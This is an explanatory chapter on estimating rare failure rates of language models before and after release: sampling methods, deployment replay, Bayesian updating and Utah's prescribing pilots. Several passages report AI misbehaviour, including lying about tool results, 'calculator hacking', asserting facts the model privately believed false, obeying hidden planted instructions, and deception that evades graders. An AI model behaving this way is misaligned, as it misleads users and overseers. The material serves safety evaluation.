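The shop could test one of its own estimates in the same way. Its expert thought that 5% of documents with hidden instructions would get into the knowledge base. If staff submitted 200 documents with harmless hidden instructions, about ten should get in. If 60 did, the estimate would rise to about 30%, and the expected cost of these attacks would rise from $225,000 a year to $1.35 million. The managers could not use a similar experiment to find out how many outsiders will attempt an attack.

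## Measuring rare failures of language models before release

A developer can measure a language model's failure rate before release, unlike the number of attackers. But by the rule of three, showing that a bad reply occurs less than once in a million conversations requires checking three million and finding no bad replies. Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rate from far fewer conversations.

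Most of these methods rely on how a language model generates text. It produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a harmless reply on one attempt and a harmful reply on another. Anyone who can see the probabilities can multiply them to calculate how likely a particular reply is, without waiting for it to appear. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5, the model will give that reply once in 1,000 attempts on average.

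### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testing a model only once on each query can miss many harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful queries from a standard test set to five openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Each model first gave one reply to each query, generated by taking the most probable token at every step. The researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each query and counted the queries that got at least one harmful reply.

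| Model | Harmful on a single try | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, repeating it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one. The 74% therefore does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful replies. But a service that answers billions of queries a day will produce many such replies.

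The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the grader, the program that decided which replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never misbehaved would seem to fail on 63% of the queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make mistakes, so some of the increase in the table may come from false alarms.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

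A developer can afford 10,000 tries on a few hundred queries, but not on everything that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger number will be. They call the chance that a query produces the bad reply its elicitation probability. The method has five steps:

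1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind that users will send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ψ = A + B ln n, where one query in n scores at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The double logarithm comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, in which these scores lie close to a straight line.

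If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same fraction. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next two are 2.67 and 1.78:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
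|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no bad reply. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a bad reply about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some as small as 100 queries, 72% did. The average error across those forecasts was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some of the other 28% must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were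 too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

In most of these tests, the "bad reply" was one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate the probability of a given sentence in a single step. A real model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled replies repeatedly and checked whether each contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

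Many harmless-looking queries can also add up. The chance of at least one bad reply among n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of the shop's 50,000 monthly conversations had a one in 100,000 chance of a disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure in a month would be 39%.

The forecast depends heavily on ten queries, so a slightly different sample can change it a lot. It also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sample, so it cannot correct for types of customers missing from the test.

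### Sampling where failures are common

Measuring the elicitation probability of even one query takes many samples if it is very low. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which statisticians have long used for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to create a version that misbehaves often, sample replies from that version, and correct for the alteration:

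P ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model gives reply xᵢ with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model gives it with probability q(xᵢ).

Suppose only one possible reply is harmful, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 replies but the altered model gives it once in five. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the total is about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

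In the experiments, 1,000 samples from the altered models generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 from the originals. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two milder failures, flattering the user and inventing facts. It helped most where the failure was rarest.

Because these estimates take little compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a query matters. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to bypass the safety training. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous paraphrase. A safety test that includes only one wording of each question may therefore be a poor guide to what users will encounter.

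A large set of wordings is more informative. If a fraction F of queries has an elicitation probability above some limit, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is one in 1,000 and n is 5,000, that chance is over 99%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. However, the random split seems to have put paraphrases of the same question on both sides, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new subjects.

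### When the altered model fails differently

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces the failures that the original produces most. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways:

| Failure | Original model | Altered model | What each case counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.0005 |
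| B | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |

The true failure rate is ten in 10,000. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about one in 10,000, ten times too low. In most of the other runs, B appears once and the estimate is about 181 in 10,000, 18 times too high. A developer who ran the test once would probably get the low figure and see no sign in the data that it was wrong.

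Long replies make this worse, because the ratio p/q for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two models differ by 5% in the same direction on every token, the ratio reaches 131 after 100 tokens and about 10²¹ after 1,000.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by retraining the altered model in stages. The researchers train the model to produce the failure more often, check whether a few samples are starting to dominate the estimate, and keep the model closer to the original if so. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, theirs needs no examples of the failure to start. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with retraining included. However, the tests of such rare events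 were not realistic. They used two small models, and the events were appearances of particular tokens, chosen because the researchers could establish the true probabilities independently. Even in this simple setting, 5% of estimates for the rarest events were typically wrong by a factor of more than about 16.

Another approach combines altered models with extrapolation. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start with two versions of a model, from before and after training that made a failure rarer. They reverse the effect of that training, continuing past the earlier version, until the failure is common enough to count. They then use the token probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how steeply the rate is changing at that point, and extrapolate back to the real model. If the rate were 10% and fell tenfold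 with each step back, it would be one in 10,000 after three steps.

Of 41 estimates for a model that writes computer code, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Neither importance sampling nor extrapolation was always more accurate. On one task, extrapolation gave 1.3 times the counted rate, while importance sampling gave less than a fiftieth of it because the altered model hardly ever made the same mistakes as the real one. On another task, extrapolation gave five times the counted rate and importance sampling gave 1.3 times.

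Some methods avoid an altered model entirely. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but pause regularly to focus more of their sampling on the half-written replies that seem most likely to end badly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics in which they repeatedly rewrite the end of a text and tend to keep the versions closer to the rare event. They tried it on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its stories were very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tested this technique on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

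An estimate of zero is hard to score when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in a million, the estimate is off by only one in a million, but it implies that the failure cannot happen. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that gives such an estimate a large but finite penalty and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. In their tests on very small models, this choice changed which method scored best. A method that usually guessed too high did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, as they would be for a catastrophic failure.

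### Models that outsiders can only query

The refund shop rents its model from a supplier, so it can send text and read the reply but cannot see or alter anything inside. That rules out nearly all of these methods, unless the supplier applies them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and replies. They break one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

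P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

They tested it on runaway replies, which waste computing power. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the replies were longer than 878 tokens. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies, kept only the changes that stayed above 878, and found that a tenth of the new replies exceeded 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next set exceeded 8,118, and about a third of the last set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

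0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003, or about one in 3,000

This took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have produced about one such reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

The method needs a failure that can be measured by degree, so that the tester can tell when a reply is getting closer to it. Reply length can be measured this way, but a disclosure either happens or does not, so the shop would have to invent a measure of how close the assistant came to revealing a record. The random prompts were also unlike anything a customer would write, and generating them from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting failure rates in use.

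| | What the tester needs | Models tested | Rarest events, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's internal workings | Five open models | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | The model itself, to retrain a copy | Two small open models | 1 in a billion |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two versions | One open model | 1 in 100,000 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Ten open models and two closed ones | 1 in 4,000 |

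### Replaying real conversations

All these methods estimate a failure rate for queries that the tester has chosen. To find out how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, a developer can replay ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI described a test of this idea on its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proceeded as follows:

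1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader, itself a language model, count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

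OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task. Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, the correlation between the forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the forecasts distinguished common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but not that the forecast rates were accurate, since forecasts that were all exactly five times too low would still have a correlation of 1. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

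OpenAI's usual tests use difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. For the kinds of disallowed content that both the replay and these tests cover, 13 rates changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in seven. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

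It was harder to beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Four of them show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
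| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it had privately treated as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was about 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

The replay did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, predicting the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases. Forecasts are meant to predict such changes, but a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change. A developer could reasonably treat a large predicted change as a reason to investigate, though two of the large falls predicted in the table turned out to be rises.

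Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They showed this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but theirs did not. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they believe was the main cause, a separate system for generating the replayed answers.

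They had also registered their predictions in advance, so the failed predictions are as visible as the successful ones. The registration was imperfect because they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the replay look less impressive.

Replayed conversations also largely avoid evaluation awareness. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

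Outsiders can try a weaker version. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The shop is better placed than most outsiders because it can replay its own conversations with any model it can rent.

### Replaying a month at the shop

Suppose the supplier offers a new model, and the shop replays last month's 50,000 conversations using that model. The current assistant issues about 50 wrong refunds a month. If the new one issued 150 in the replay, the managers would see the increase before any customer used it.

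They would learn much less about disclosures. Even at ten a year, the top of the managers' range, a month of conversations would contain fewer than one disclosure on average and have a 43% chance of containing none. OpenAI's replay is much larger, but the company says it still cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

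The shop could lower this floor by replaying more of the conversations it considers dangerous and then correcting for their share, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future refinement. Suppose 1% of conversations involve a shared account, and the shop replays 50,000 of those and finds ten disclosures, or one in 5,000. Shared-account conversations then add one disclosure per 500,000 conversations overall, or 1.2 a year. The managers would have to test the other 99% of conversations separately.

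The assistant also uses tools, and a replay must not send real refunds. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated conversations. Tools that depend on live data return invented responses in the correct format, while the agent still decides which tools to use and in what order. The paper reports that a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and that the tests caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But a simulated login system will not attach the wrong customer number unless someone programs it to, so these tests would miss the shop's most worrying fault.

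OpenAI tried to make simulated tools more realistic, using about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had worked with a coding agent. One model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses. A second model then tried to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the first model lacked that access, the rate was 11.6%.

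### From failure rates to harm

Current methods still largely cannot measure rare failures in long tasks. OpenAI's replay of chats generates only the next reply, and Angell and colleagues also tested single replies. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which changes its next input. A mistake at the fortieth call may not cause damage until the two-hundredth, and a test that stops after one reply will miss it.

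Grader errors are hard to detect because they affect the forecast and the check after release in the same way. Suppose a failure occurs in ten of 100,000 replies. The grader catches nine of them but also flags 100 harmless replies, so the measured rate is 109 per 100,000. If the same grader finds the same rate after release, the forecast looks perfect even though it is almost 11 times the true rate. Staff can remove the false alarms by rereading the 109 flagged replies, but they cannot easily find failures that the grader misses. The grader may miss deception because it often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always show what the model is doing.

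Attackers do not behave like a random sample of users. An attacker who finds a wording that works 19% of the time will keep using it, so the average over all wordings no longer matters. Even a query that succeeds only once in 1,000 tries gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 700 attempts. The shop could limit how often one customer may repeat a request, and measured probabilities would help it choose the limit. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and the replayed conversations come from people using an older model.

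A bad reply does not always lead to harm, because dangerous instructions may be wrong or may reach someone who does not intend to use them. To estimate the harm, an analyst has to put the measured rate of bad replies into a scenario model. In the shop's scenario of the planted document, the assistant obeyed hidden instructions 30% of the time. If better measurement showed the true rate was 3%, the expected loss would fall from $225,000 a year to $22,500, but it would still depend on the estimate of 15 attackers a year, which is a judgement.

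## Updating a failure estimate as evidence accumulates

An estimate such as 15 attackers a year starts as a judgement, but the shop can revise it as attacks do or do not occur. Gutfraind and Bier expect risk analysis for AI to develop in the same way. They think estimated frequencies "may offer more cost-effective risk mitigations" than qualitative strategies, but say the necessary data are rarely available for AI today.

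The advice assumes that data will arrive, that it will concern the hazards that matter, that it will stay valid, and that the resulting numbers will justify cheaper safeguards. All four assumptions are reasonable for wrong refunds. They are harder to meet for disclosures, partly because good safeguards prevent disclosures and so leave the shop with less data.

### A clean year at the shop

Bayesian updating combines a prior with new data to give a revised distribution. For a failure rate, analysts often use a gamma distribution as the prior, because they can update it by simple addition. It has two parameters. The "shape", a, works like a number of failures already seen, and the "rate parameter", b, works like the number of conversations in which they occurred. If the shop then observes s disclosures in n conversations, its mean estimate becomes

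(a + s) / (b + n)

Suppose the managers choose a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 200,000, as if they had already seen two disclosures in 200,000 conversations. The mean is one disclosure per 100,000 conversations, or six a year. After a year of 600,000 clean conversations, the mean falls to 2/800,000, which is 2.5 per million or 1.5 a year. If one disclosure occurs that year, the mean is instead 3/800,000, or 3.75 per million. The shop would then need another eight clean months to bring the mean down to 2.5 per million.

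A year without disclosures therefore cuts the estimate by three quarters, to 1.5 a year. The $200,000 safeguard is still worth buying, because it pays for itself above 0.8 disclosures a year and at 1.5 would save $375,000 before subtracting its price. However, the probability that the true rate is below 0.8 has risen from 3% to 29%.

This calculation assumes that conversations are independent and that the shop notices every disclosure. If the shop hears of only one disclosure in ten, 600,000 conversations with no reported disclosure provide as much evidence as 60,000 in which every disclosure would be noticed. The mean then falls to 7.7 per million conversations, which is 4.6 a year instead of 1.5 a year.

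### How much the prior matters

The managers could have started with a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter of 50,000, which has the same mean but reflects much less certainty. They could also have used either of their earlier weightings of 0.1, 1 and 10 disclosures a year. The table gives the mean number of disclosures a year under each prior.

| Prior | At the start | After a clean year | After a year with one disclosure |
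|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, 2 and 200,000 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, 0.5 and 50,000 | 6 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| Equal weights on 0.1, 1 and 10 | 3.7 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

After a year without failures, managers who started with the first prior would buy the safeguard, and those who started with any of the other three would not. The two gamma priors had the same mean, but after updating on the same data, their estimates differ by a factor of more than three. The estimate from the less certain prior fell further because that prior is equivalent to only 50,000 conversations, compared with the 600,000 actually observed.

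More clean data would end this disagreement. After 26 clean months, the estimate from the first prior would also fall to 0.8, and nobody would have reason to buy the safeguard at that price. But the managers have to decide today, and by then the assistant may run on a different model.

### The least favourable prior

Few managers could defend the exact curve of a gamma prior, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 50% confident that disclosures happen at most once in ten years". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

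Suppose the claim is that disclosures happen less than 0.8 times a year. Following Salako and Zhao's theorem for independent tests, the least favourable prior puts 50% of the probability at exactly 0.1 a year and the other 50% just above 0.8, because a system that only just misses the target is the hardest to tell apart from one that meets it. The prior puts no probability on ten a year, since a year without disclosures would almost rule out such a high rate and so increase confidence in the claim.

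If θ is the starting confidence, the confidence after T clean years is at least

θe^(−0.1T) / (θe^(−0.1T) + (1 − θ)e^(−0.8T))

Each exponential is the chance of T clean years at that rate. The result depends heavily on θ:

| Starting confidence in at most 0.1 a year | Confidence in less than 0.8 after one clean year | Clean years needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 67% | 4.2 |
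| 75% | 86% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.1 |

The conservative method also shows how much confidence comes from the shape of a convenient prior. The less certain gamma prior gives a 10% probability to a rate of at most 0.1 a year and, after a clean year, an 81% probability to a rate below 0.8. A manager who asserted only the initial 10%, and nothing about the rest of the prior, could claim just a 19% probability of a rate below 0.8 after the same clean year. Salako and Zhao found the same pattern in an example where a standard prior gave more confidence than the conservative method, although both were consistent with the same initial statement.

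One objection is that nobody believes the least favourable prior, which is a device for finding a guaranteed minimum and changes with the question. The managers could not use it to calculate an expected annual cost, for instance, because a different prior would be the worst one for that purpose. They would also need evidence for their starting confidence, which the method can't supply. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to have substantial confidence before testing begins, so that unreliable systems do not use up the testing budget.

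### Carrying a record over to a new version

Suppose the supplier replaces the model after the clean year. The managers think the old record is relevant but not fully, so they count it at half weight. The 600,000 clean conversations become 300,000, and under the first gamma prior the estimate is

2 / (200,000 + 300,000) = 4 per million, or 2.4 a year

At full weight it would be 2.5 per million, and at zero weight it would return to 10.

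Half weight is a judgement, and it can represent more than one belief. The managers might instead think there is a 50% chance that the new model fails as rarely as the old one, and a 50% chance that the old record is irrelevant. Their estimate would then be 6.25 per million, halfway between 2.5 and 10. After another clean year, it would fall to 1.6 per million, below the 1.8 from half weight, because the clean year also makes it more likely that the new model resembles the old one.

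Frequent replacement limits what a long record can ever show. If a new model arrives every five months, each one handles 250,000 conversations. A shop that discards the old data each time can never bring its 95% upper bound below 7.2 disclosures a year. If it halves the weight of all earlier data at each replacement, the total approaches

250,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 500,000

The bound then never falls below 3.6 a year, even after decades without a disclosure. The assumption that data stay valid therefore matters as much as the assumption that data will arrive.

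Assessors can also use conservative methods to apply evidence from one version of a system to the next. Salako and Zhao describe work by Littlewood and colleagues (2020) on systems that replace an older one or move to a new setting, when evidence suggests that the new situation is no worse. In the simplest case, an assessor who is 95% confident that the old model met a target, and 90% confident that the new model is no worse, can be at least 85% confident that the new model meets it. Evidence for the 90% is difficult to find. Replaying last month's conversations could provide it for wrong refunds, but the replay would probably produce no disclosures from either model.

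### The shift happens one hazard at a time

Fifty failures are enough to estimate a rate to within about 30%. The shop records 50 wrong refunds in a month, but recording 50 disclosures would take 50 years if they happened once a year, and 500 years if they happened once every ten years.

With that much data on refunds, even a bad prior does little harm. Suppose a manager first guessed one wrong refund per 10,000 conversations, when the true rate was 10, and used a gamma prior with a shape of 2. The estimate would rise to 7.4 per 10,000 after one month and 9.7 after a year.

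The refund data can also make a safeguard cheaper, as Gutfraind and Bier hope. Staff now review about 2,050 approved refunds a month. At five minutes each and $25 an hour, this costs about $4,270 and prevents $2,000 of wrong refunds. If the records showed that the riskiest fifth of claims contained 80% of the wrong approvals, reviewing only those claims would cost about $850 and still prevent $1,600. Staff should also check some of the other claims at random, or customers will learn which claims are never reviewed.

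Without a list of past disclosures, the managers can't tell which conversations are dangerous, so they can't safely remove a check from the rest. Their best reasons for confidence are still qualitative, such as the short program that blocks requests for other customers' records.

An organisation can use measured rates for one hazard and qualitative analysis for another in the same system, and may have to do so permanently. Most of the expected loss may come from a hazard that has produced no incidents, so it is misleading to say that the whole system has "moved to data-informed methods" just because most of its incidents can now be counted.

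### Near misses

Some of the events that lead to a disclosure are common enough to count. Suppose the shop's output filter blocks 18 wrongly fetched records in a year, and a test with planted records shows that it stops 90% of them. The assistant probably fetched about 20 wrong records, so about two reached customers. If the shop has heard of none, it may have been lucky, since there is a 14% chance of no disclosures when two are expected. Customers may also have seen other people's records and not reported it. The near misses give the managers a reason to search the transcripts.

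This estimate covers only one route to disclosure. The login fault also defeats the filter, so it causes disclosures without first causing near misses. A near-miss log is least informative about common-cause failures, which defeat the safeguards that would have recorded them. Nuclear regulators have long analysed near misses as precursors of accidents, and they use models of the whole plant to judge how close each one came to becoming an accident.

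Counts of near misses also depend on people's willingness to report them. If the shop praised staff for reporting problems and the count doubled, the assistant might be no more dangerous than before. If the shop rewarded them for a low count, the log would become useless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tries to avoid this incentive in its medical pilots, where an AI must hand difficult cases to a person. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat such a handover as the tool working correctly, and agreements are written so that a company gains nothing from fewer handovers.

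### Incident databases and reporting duties

An organisation with no disclosures of its own might look to other organisations' incidents. Jackson and colleagues see public incident records as useful for building risk models and checking them against past events, but their workshop participants described several problems besides missing totals. Developers may publicise successes and not failures. Records often show that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used. It can also be hard to decide how much of an incident to attribute to the AI and how much to the people involved. Common software vulnerability databases typically don't record an AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

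To measure how much AI adds to cybercrime, analysts need to know how much crime there would be without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to disappear from the records as criminals adopt AI in ways that investigators can't see. Researchers would then have to rely on uplift studies with volunteers.

New laws will produce more reports and reduce the dependence on news coverage. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to report critical safety incidents. But these requirements cover only severe incidents, so a regulator may receive few reports and none about a customer who saw a stranger's invoice. The regulator would also need usage totals from the developers to turn the reports into rates.

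Reporting laws can also create false trends. If half as many incidents occurred next year but companies reported four times as large a share of them, the number of reports would double. To correct for this, an analyst would need an independent estimate of the share reported, for example from an audit of a random sample of logs. The refund shop can use incident reports most reliably to add hazards to its list, because one incident at another company shows that a failure is possible but not how often to expect it.

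### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tied the oversight of medical AI to accumulating evidence. In October 2026 the state approved a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The stages and patient numbers below come from *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), and the last column applies the rule of three.

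| Patients | What the physician does | What a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Error rates above about 3% |
| Second stage: 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | Error rates above about 0.6% |
| Third stage: no number given | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages slightly differently. In its account, two physicians approve each prescription at first, reviews then become weekly, and the final stage has monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. The office says pilots move out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that companies that miss a benchmark do not advance.

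To leave the first stage, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians. Five disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions would still meet this requirement, but the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 10%. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of meeting the requirement over 100 prescriptions. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is just above the requirement.

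Disagreement may be harmless, since two doctors can reasonably choose different creams. It is more dangerous to treat someone the system should have turned away, such as a pregnant patient. The state calls the rules that exclude these patients "hard stops" and requires that none be missed before a pilot advances. The strength of this evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop. If there were 20 among 500 and the system caught them all, that would only rule out a miss rate above 14%.

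Utah limits the harm from such errors by allowing the AI to prescribe only certain creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable if the usual result is irritated skin. If a wrong prescription could kill, and the state would accept one such error in 10,000, the same rule would require 30,000 cases without an error. The office applies this reasoning qualitatively, and is less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

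Utah also had to decide which cases to count together. An earlier pilot uses an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. The AI could originally advance to the second phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total, but the office changed this to 250 within each group of medications. Spread evenly over ten groups, the original 250 would have given each group only 25, and a clean record in a group would have ruled out only error rates above 11%. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list the AI may renew.

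In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, disputing whether its first safeguards were enough. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reply about the first phase, but it doesn't establish how much evidence should be enough to end that phase.

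Early results from the pilot show why incident counts should be combined with other methods. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Reviewers rated the disagreements between the AI and clinicians as minor to moderate in risk at most. Yet an outside red team found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose, which a record of typical users couldn't have revealed. The office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

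Looser oversight also slows the collection of evidence. When physicians review every prescription, 3,000 cases without an error are enough to rule out an error rate above one in 1,000. If they review only 10%, the AI has to issue 30,000 prescriptions to provide the same evidence. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect a large deterioration, but it is a poor way to learn about rare errors. A monthly sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one error if the error rate has risen to 2%, but only about a 10% chance if the rate is one in 1,000.

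### When to return to qualitative analysis

A change to the system can make its record irrelevant to some hazards and leave it valid for others. A new model may change how often the assistant approves a false claim, but it doesn't change how often the login system attaches the wrong number. The managers should identify which hazards on their list the change could affect and reduce the weight of the old data only for those.

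New users can matter as much as a new model. If the shop starts serving companies whose employees share an account, the assistant's clean record with individual customers is weak evidence of how it will perform for those companies. A new tool may create a hazard that could not occur before. Once the assistant can send email, it can send a record to the wrong address, and its clean conversations without email provide no evidence about that risk. In both cases the shop needs a new hazard analysis to know what to count. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a separate safety case template for changes, with one claim that the agreed changes are adequate and another that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly.

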